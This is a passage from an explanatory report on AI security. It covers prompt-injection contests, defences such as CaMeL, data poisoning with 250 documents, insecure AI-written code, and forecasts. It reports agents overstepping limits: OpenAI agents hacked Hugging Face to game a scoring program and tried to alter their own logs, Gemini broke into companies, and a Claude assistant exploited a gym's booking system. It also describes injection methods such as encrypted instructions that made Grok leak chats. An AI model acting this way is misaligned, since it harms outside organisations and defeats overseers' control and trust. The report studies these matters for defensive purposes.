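*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants planted text in an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

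Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. But the rates include many failed attempts, and an attacker can test attacks in private and plant only text that works. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks in their collection that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

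Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test with stronger attacks, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed. The 63% rate suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others.

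### Results for newer agents

Anthropic's models have improved since then. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on 1,130 attacks from a later contest, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

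Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026, but when it operated a computer through the screen, attackers had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's July tests cover three settings, shown here for models that reason before they act:

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards | Scenarios in which Opus 5 failed at least once, without and with safeguards |
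|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% of attempts | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through the screen | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

The coding row shows that a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. Fewer than six attempts in a thousand succeeded against the unprotected model, yet in a third of the scenarios at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

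The browser result is the most impressive, but a model with a perfect score on 129 scenarios could still fail in about 2% of similar ones. A determined attacker may also do better than the coding results suggest, because Anthropic's contractor had optimised the attacks against earlier models. Other companies publish less. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to other services, and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

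An injection can do damage even when the agent doesn't obey it, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as judged by an AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the most resistant, with 8.4% of attacks succeeding, but it completed only 52.6% of its ordinary tasks when attacks were present, down from 75.0% without them.

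### Attacks on live products

In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* described an attack that Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa developed against Grok, xAI's assistant. The attacker puts encrypted instructions on a web page together with the key. A filter that scans the page detects only scrambled text, but Grok decrypts the instructions while trying to summarise the page, follows them and sends the user's chats to the attacker. Grok was still leaking data when the report came out, two months after xAI learned of the flaw. A similar attack that week took a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

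Both were demonstrations, and SC Media mentions no victims. But they are stronger evidence than a laboratory score, because they worked on products people were using, with whatever safeguards the makers had installed. Some scientists have also tried injection, hiding instructions in their manuscripts for AI reviewers to write a favourable report. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents.

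### Why filters and training have not held

The simplest defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text and tells the model to focus on that text, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Other defences filter incoming text for suspected injections or train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them.

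*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks. In the new tests, attackers could see how a defence responded and revise their text. The attacks came from search programs, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks and more than 95% of the adaptive ones. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a formality that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, offers little protection against this because the model treats the attacker's task as a step in carrying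 out that request.

Training has improved much since 2025, as the results for Opus 5 show, but attackers have improved too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from several teams of AI agents. Each agent proposes a text to plant, receives a score for how close the target model came to obeying, and revises the text. The agents share notes and can see the best attempts so far.

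Kurakin and colleagues deliberately made the planted instructions harmless, because a model that refuses a dangerous instruction, such as one to delete files, may simply have recognised the danger. In one of their 100 scenarios, an agent books a tutoring session, and text in the booking system's reply tells it to record someone's health readings. A model that refuses must have noticed that the instruction didn't come from the user. The attacker reliably succeeded even against models that had done well in earlier tests, and every target became less resistant when the attacker used a more capable model. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash were the least resistant.

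The researchers gave the attacker a score after every try and switched off the safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products. They tested only Gemini and open-weight models, so the results don't show how Opus 5 would have done. Some models might also obey a harmless order but refuse a harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues reply that steps that each look innocent can cause harm together. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine tasks, but combined they make a ransomware attack.

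Neither filtering nor training alone has therefore held against attackers who adapt, but combining them does better. In the browser tests, Anthropic's safeguards used one filter on the material the model reads and another on the actions it is about to take. The second filter can stop a dangerous action even if the first missed the text that caused it. It is less certain how well this combination holds against an attacker who spends weeks studying both filters.

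Experts disagree about whether prompt injection can be completely solved. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in general, but he sees rapid progress on specific cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A commenter on Schneier's post objected that the problem may be limited to current models, which read all input as one stream, and that other designs might avoid it.

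### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and others proposed in 2025, is designed to limit the damage if a model is fooled. It uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program setting out every step of the task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't use tools.

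Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March accounts to the address in the accountant's latest email. The privileged model writes a program that finds the email, extracts an address from it and sends the file there. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the mailbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one.

The hidden text might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels before each use of a tool. A company could set a rule that financial documents never go to an address taken from an email unless the user confirms it. Ordinary program code enforces the rule, so more persuasive text doesn't weaken the protection.

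Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure there than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the agent to the tools it seems to need, with a fairly small loss of usefulness. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time against agents protected by CaMeL or by DRIFT, another defence built into the system around the model. With no defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 50.4% of the time in one test and 34.7% in another.

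How much these designs reduce task completion varies widely. With no attacks under way, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 28.1% with one of the two designs. This is partly because CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing the material. It can handle "send the accounts to this address", but not "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the instructions are in the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the reduction will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

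Attackers can also falsify data instead of giving the model instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes 108 attacks that imitate the marks separating fields in a record, so that a model mistakes an outsider's text for a trusted field, such as a sender's name. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent. Using two models reduced the rate to 25.0%. Adding labels reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%, because CaMeL's code lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. CaMeL's developers can fix this bug without changing the design.

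A company can get some of the protection without these systems by limiting what an agent can access. Anthropic warns that injection is most dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user. An assistant that only summarises web pages doesn't need access to the user's mailbox, and without that access the worst outcome is a bad summary. Asking the user to approve important actions also helps, though in the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, a participant approved a forbidden target because the agent had included it in a list of options.

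### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to influence a model before anyone uses it. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes documents there, hoping they will enter the training data and change the model's behaviour. The attacker may be trying to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

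Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 were not.

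For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that bigger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the larger amount of clean text in their training data.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first and longest stage of training, without further training to turn the model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a switch from English to German. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data.

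The researchers tested harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They planted a trigger that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. But an attacker would have to add poisoned examples to a developer's fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors rather than the open web.

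The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a few hundred web pages could teach a model a behaviour more useful to an attacker, such as writing insecure code for one company, or whether that behaviour would survive the later stages of training. It also doesn't show whether the same number of documents would be enough for today's leading models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Developers filter their data, so an attacker may have to publish many more documents to get enough of them into the training set.

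The study has direct evidence for one defence, further training on clean text. This slowly weakened the switch to German, but the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned text into the data, and they could not explain why. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't rely on this defence. Controlling the sources of fine-tuning data is easier, because there is much less of it.

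### Tools, plug-ins and packages

Agents also depend on software that other people wrote. A plug-in connects an agent to a service such as a calendar, and a package is ready-made code that a program can use. A malicious package can steal passwords as soon as an agent or a person installs it. A plug-in can also do harm through its description, which the agent reads to learn how to use it. Whoever controls the description can put an injection there, and the agent may follow it even if the plug-in's code is harmless.

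Coding agents can also be manipulated by text in the projects they work on. Dziemian and colleagues planted text in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, for example to make the agent add a hidden way into the program. These attempts succeeded 2.51% of the time, about half the rate for agents that used other tools.

Models can create an opening for attackers by making up package names. Suppose a developer asks an agent to read data from an old type of pump controller, and the agent tries to install "pumpreader-tools", a plausible but nonexistent package. The installation fails harmlessly. But an attacker who asks the same model similar questions may come across the name, register it on the public site from which agents download packages, and upload malware under it. The next agent to invent the name will install the malware without an error. The attack requires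 no access to the victim or the model's training data, but it works only if the model invents the same name again.

A company can let agents install only from a list of packages it has approved, at fixed versions, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any change to the file. An invented name isn't on the list, so the installation fails. This is a stronger defence than checking that a package exists, which doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. A package may already be malicious when the company approves it, so the agent should also run on an isolated machine without passwords or customer data. If the company forgets to update the list, it keeps using old versions after their makers have fixed the flaws in them.

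### Theft of model weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are stored in files that a thief can copy. The thief can then use a closed model as if it were open-weight, and defenders lose any head start that restricted access gave them. The developer can't undo the theft with a patch or a new password.

Because the files that hold a model's weights are large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that store them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes just over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. The model's ordinary answers are short texts, so the servers can still send many of them under the lower limit. The limit gives staff time to notice the theft, but it doesn't stop an employee who can walk out with a disk. To prevent that, the developer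 has to restrict who can reach the files and keep them encrypted wherever they are stored.

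## Insecure AI-written code and damage done by AI agents at work

AI systems can also do harm when nobody is attacking them, through the code they write and the actions they take during ordinary tasks.

### Early trials with programmers

The first controlled trials compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that the code of participants with an assistant was significantly less secure, yet these participants more often thought their code was safe. Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect. People who wrote C code with an assistant produced 10% more security bugs than people without one, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

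Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested assistants that suggested short pieces of code, which a person accepted or edited. Today's agents write whole programs, and many users check only that the program works. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues observed may matter more now, since a user who trusts the code has little reason to read it.

### Code that works and code that is secure

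Ordinary tests seldom reveal insecure code, because they mostly check how a program handles ordinary input. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether six recent models wrote code that was both working and secure. They collected 150 real vulnerabilities, mostly from the CVE register, and removed the code around each one from its project. An agent then had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, in which the agent wrote a function, whole files or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and then tried the original attack on it.

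In one task, Kimi K3 rewrote a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a default setting under which the uploaded file determines which program objects are created. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted setting and passed both sets of tests.

Across the 450 tasks, the models wrote working code 73.6% to 91.3% of the time. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure only 25.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues then repeated the tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

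| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder costs nothing and helped three of the models a lot. But nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs still had the flaw.

The models wrote working code without the flaw in 34.3% of attempts when the flaw was a memory error, but in only 0.7% when it exposed private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that memory errors are easier to avoid because careful code checks the size of its input anyway. To decide which data a response may reveal, an agent has to consider who will use the program and who might attack it. The reminder hardly helped with flaws that exposed private information.

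Other tests give similar results. Attacks succeed against about half of the working programs in BaxBench, a test of server applications, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for real projects. By the same measure, 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs in Wu's test were vulnerable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best agent in SecureVibeBench, which uses C and C++, wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time, measured across all tasks rather than only those where the code worked.

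An agent that does more work doesn't reliably get better results. *DualGauge* (2025) found that agents often wrote their own tests and submitted the code once it passed them. In Wu's test, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and had the highest score.

The three-quarters figure does not apply to all AI-written code, because Wu and colleagues used only places where a programmer had already made a security mistake, and they favoured the harder ones. Models may also have learned the faulty original code in training. Experts examined 20 failures per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including its flaw.

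### Whether people write safer code

Tests like Wu's can't show whether people would write more secure code than AI. The original code would fail every security test, but only because the researchers chose it for its flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that most such tests have no matching sample of human code.

An older study by Asare and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They gave GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, situations in which human programmers had introduced flaws in C and C++. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, Copilot reproduced the flawed code more often than the corrected version, but less consistently than a human programmer would. Together with the 10% difference that Sandoval and colleagues found, this suggests that early assistants were not dramatically worse than people. The evidence is too old to show whether the same is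 true of current agents.

The amount of code may matter more than the rate of flaws. If a team using AI agents writes ten times as much code as before, with half as many flaws per line, it produces five times as many flaws. Somebody has to find these flaws, and people can't read code as fast as agents write it.

### Reviewing a million lines

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, contained 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In May 2026 its creator used Claude agents to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute and that the change added more than a million lines. A person who reviewed 300 lines an hour would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read them all.

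Sumner instead had two other agents review each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and instructed them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious errors, including code that would have released the same memory twice. Bun also had a test suite of a million checks that worked equally well with the new language.

Sumner mostly watched the process and corrected the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when told to make every part of the program compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

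Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and Sumner, who works at Anthropic, says that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), an outside programmer, found traces of the new version in an installed copy of Claude Code. Such wide use is good evidence that the translation works but weaker evidence that it is secure, since a flaw can stay hidden until someone looks for it. Bun was also easier to check than most software, because the old program and its tests already defined what the new one should do. A company that asks agents for an entirely new program has no old version or existing tests to check it against.

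Wu's results suggest using different models to write and review code. The best model wrote secure, working code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six models did so for 198. A reviewing model from another company might therefore notice flaws that the model that wrote the code would miss. No model succeeded on the other 252 tasks, so this kind of review would leave many flaws in place.

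### Lost work and outages

An agent that can run commands can also do damage before any of its code reaches a user. Sumner describes two such cases at Bun, and OpenAI describes one in its own research systems.

| Task | Permission | Damage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate Bun's files | To change a folder that many agents shared | Within about two minutes, agents ran commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved changes | Ban on those commands; agents divided among four copies of the project |
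| Get Bun's tests to pass | To run very demanding tests on a shared machine | The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times | Enforced limits on memory and processor use |
| Solve hacking exercises at OpenAI | To use an internal service that supplies software packages | Heavy use by agents put the service out of action on July 4, 2026 | OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter access |

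All three cases happened in development or research, where outages do relatively little harm. If an agent with similar permissions had made the same mistakes in a hospital's booking system, it could have cancelled appointments.

Sumner's remedies also show how an instruction differs from a barrier. The ban on certain commands was an instruction, and it worked only as long as the agents followed it. The limits on memory and processor use were a barrier, because the operating system enforced them without relying on the agents to comply. But those limits did not cover disk space, and the crashes continued.

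### Agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, both with reduced safeguards, on the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym. Hundreds of agents running on these models instead took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The barriers meant to contain the agents failed or had gaps in this case and in the other testing incidents that companies disclosed that summer.

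OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, a week after the worst of it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test.

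OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), says that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

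The attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents had spent days preparing for a check on whether their exploits used the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the public version of ExploitGym includes this check, but OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also isolated its tests more tightly and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's later decoy tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked none of the targets, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol.

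Google had a smaller case in May 2026, when the testing company Irregular asked Gemini to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in public. It stopped when it recognised the companies were real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says it reportedly took no information. Google contacted the companies, and Irregular changed its testing procedures.

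After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). There may therefore be other cases that neither the victims nor the agents' operators have discovered. In the incident at the UK institute AISI, Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 unauthorised actions, according to the news agency AAP.

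In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Such behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes an Australian who asked a Claude-based assistant for a place in a busy class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to get around the restrictions. This is a single case, but it is worrying because the request had nothing to do with hacking.

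### Disobedience or unauthorised means

Experts disagree about whether to call the agents at Hugging Face "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In this view, OpenAI set a goal and removed the usual safeguards, and the system pursued the goal by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the agents had no malicious goals of their own.

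The agents' written reasoning supports parts of both readings. Their actions began with the assigned task, and nearly all the tasks they discussed with each other were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But some agents showed awareness of the limits. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused until a second agent told it to go ahead. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions, though OpenAI found little sign that they meant to deceive people and not just the scoring program.

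Most plausibly, the agents pursued their assigned goal in ways they had reason to think nobody had authorised. Clearer instructions would help when an agent doesn't know what it is allowed to do, as may have been true of Gemini until it recognised its mistake. They are less likely to be enough when an agent knowingly crosses a limit, and developers would also have to change the training that may have taught it to do so. OpenAI found that a research model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that the model tried to probe its surroundings more often as training went on.

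From OpenAI's side, the event was an accidental safety failure, but Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any skilled intruder.

### Safety principles and capable agents

Engineers have long built systems expecting parts to fail. Several of their principles apply to agents, but most of these only work if the faulty part doesn't look for a way around its limits.

Least permission means giving each component only the access that its task requires. An agent that prepares invoices may need to read the customer list but not to delete it. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent will need, so companies are tempted to grant too much. An agent may find and use a spare permission that an ordinary program might leave unused for years. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time.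 The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. Agents can also acquire permissions that their operator never gave them, as they did when they used other people's exposed credentials at Hugging Face.

A second principle is to make actions reversible. If an agent deletes the pump maker's designs, the company can restore them from a backup, as long as the agent could not delete the backup too. But the company cannot take back an email or a file once an outsider has it. It can require a person to approve irreversible actions like these. This works for a few important decisions a day, but if an agent asks for approval hundreds of times, people are likely to stop reading the requests carefully.

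Independent barriers protect a system when one of them fails. Suppose three barriers each stop 99 out of 100 attempts and fail independently. An accident that must pass all three at once will do so one time in a million. An agent that keeps its progress after each barrier can work on them one at a time, and needs only about 300 attempts on average. Agents that share what they learn each need even fewer. OpenAI therefore recommends overlapping controls that prevent, detect and limit an intrusion, and advises companies to assume that any single control may fail.

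Detecting an agent's attack restores much of the lost protection if the agent is stopped after the first barrier. But after the June 27 alert, the test continued during the investigation. An automatic pause followed by a review, similar to the response the FBI recommends against intruders, would have prevented that mistake. False alarms would do little harm in a research test but more in a hospital.

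AI agents also need a safe way to stop when they can't finish a job. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved, and agents were more likely to join the attack when their task was hard and they had more room to keep reasoning. Limiting their effort and giving them an acceptable way to report failure should make such behaviour less common. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the harness and standing instructions from the public version of ChatGPT.

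## Surveys, official assessments and forecasts

Statistics and incident reports describe attacks only after they happen, so governments and companies rely partly on surveys, official assessments and forecasts to decide in advance what to defend. Some of these are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### A forecast from 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks unless defences improved. The 26 authors considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within the next five years, up to early 2023. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a poll at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months.

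The authors also sketched eight ways to misuse AI in digital security, which they did not intend as definite forecasts. Four of them can be compared with well-documented evidence:

| Scenario from 2018 | Evidence since then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, personalised deception, perhaps eventually with a false face on a video call | The fake video call at Arup in January 2024; trials of AI-written phishing | Correct, though the video call came a year after the five-year period |
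| Automated discovery of flaws and writing of exploits | Google's agent found a new flaw in SQLite in 2024; criminals had a zero-day exploit by May 2026 that AI probably helped write | Correct, but late |
| Hacking software that selects targets, avoids detection and adapts to the victim | Campaigns run largely by AI agents since 2025; GPT-6 Astra still failed about half of its evasion tests | Mostly correct, but late |
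| Poisoned training data that damages an AI product or plants a backdoor | Experiments with 250 poisoned documents | Possible, but with little evidence of real use |

Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change but expected AI hacking too early. Miessler's ledger lists no attack for 2024 in which AI ran any part. The Black Hat poll's prediction was probably too early as well, but nobody can prove it because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, investigators find it hard to tell AI from human labour or simple automation.

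The prediction that existing threats would expand is the best supported of the three general predictions. It covered more attackers, more attacks and more targets worth attacking. The cheap campaign against company websites in September 2026 is good evidence for the last two. It is harder to establish whether there are more attackers, because nobody has a count of them.

Whether AI has introduced new threats depends on what counts as new. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and found that all fitted existing categories. But the catalogue does not yet have a category for an agent that directs a whole intrusion or changes its plan without a person, so the comparison could not have revealed the main novelty. Brundage and colleagues were right that AI would introduce new threats under their broader definition, which covers attacks that people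 could not practically carry out before, such as imitating a particular voice, and attacks on AI systems themselves.

They also expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute. The phishing trial by Czybik and colleagues supports the first two predictions, because AI made personalised messages cheap enough to send to thousands of people, although a human expert's messages still worked better. The evidence on attribution is mixed. Google could not name the group behind exploit_agent, but attackers who use a commercial model leave their prompts with its provider, which is how Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign.

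In one hypothetical scenario in the 2018 report, better tools for finding security flaws first make large companies safer. A year or two later, criminals adopt the tools and release ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of old phones, laptops and household devices. Emergency countermeasures then break millions more. No known AI-assisted campaign has come close to that scale. The gap between well-defended companies and everyone else has proved more realistic, as has the danger of hurried repairs.

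### The British assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expresses likelihood in its forecasts with fixed terms such as "unlikely", "realistic possibility" and "almost certain". Each term stands for a range of probabilities on a scale that British intelligence analysts share, which makes the forecasts easier to check than most. The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

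| Date | Judgement | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 | Correct, as far as the public record shows |
| January 2024 | Over two years, AI will give attackers minimal help, or none, in moving through a network | Probably too low: Claude explored victims' networks in the 2025 espionage campaign |
| January 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Reported attacks with AI rose; its effect on the total is unknown |
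| May 2025 | Skilled criminals will highly likely try to get around the safeguards on AI models and AI-based tools for security testing | Close to what happened with ARTEX |
| May 2025 | The time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation will almost certainly fall further | Plausible, but the available figures are not comparable |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Disputed since November 2026 |

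The last forecast matters most because the NCSC added that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". Eighteen months later, Google described exploit_agent as the first attack that AI had run from beginning to end. It is unclear whether this contradicts the forecast, because the NCSC did not define "advanced". The system wrote its own exploits, which most criminals can't do, but they targeted flaws that already had patches.

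Even a clear contradiction would be only weak evidence that the NCSC had judged badly. If "unlikely" means a probability of about 30%, then about three in ten events with that label should happen. Testing the NCSC's judgement would require checking many of its forecasts to see whether "unlikely" events happen about as often as the label implies. Six judgements are too few for this, especially as several have no clear outcome.

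Both assessments also include caveats that make them harder to prove wrong. The first assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to transform society. The second warned that "technical surprise is likely". These caveats are sensible in such a fast-changing field, but they make it unclear how much weight to give the rest of each assessment.

The NCSC's test of whether its forecast came true is also weak. In 2024 it wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively, but such a rise could also come from more criminals, more internet-connected devices or better detection. A later NCSC announcement stated as fact that criminals use AI to increase the volume and heighten the impact of attacks. This is nearly the wording of the 2024 forecast, which the announcement also mentions. Without separate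 data, the announcement doesn't show that the forecast came true.

### A judgement overtaken in nine weeks

Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on February 3, 2026, with the backing of more than 30 countries. They concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and people still had to divide the work into manageable parts.

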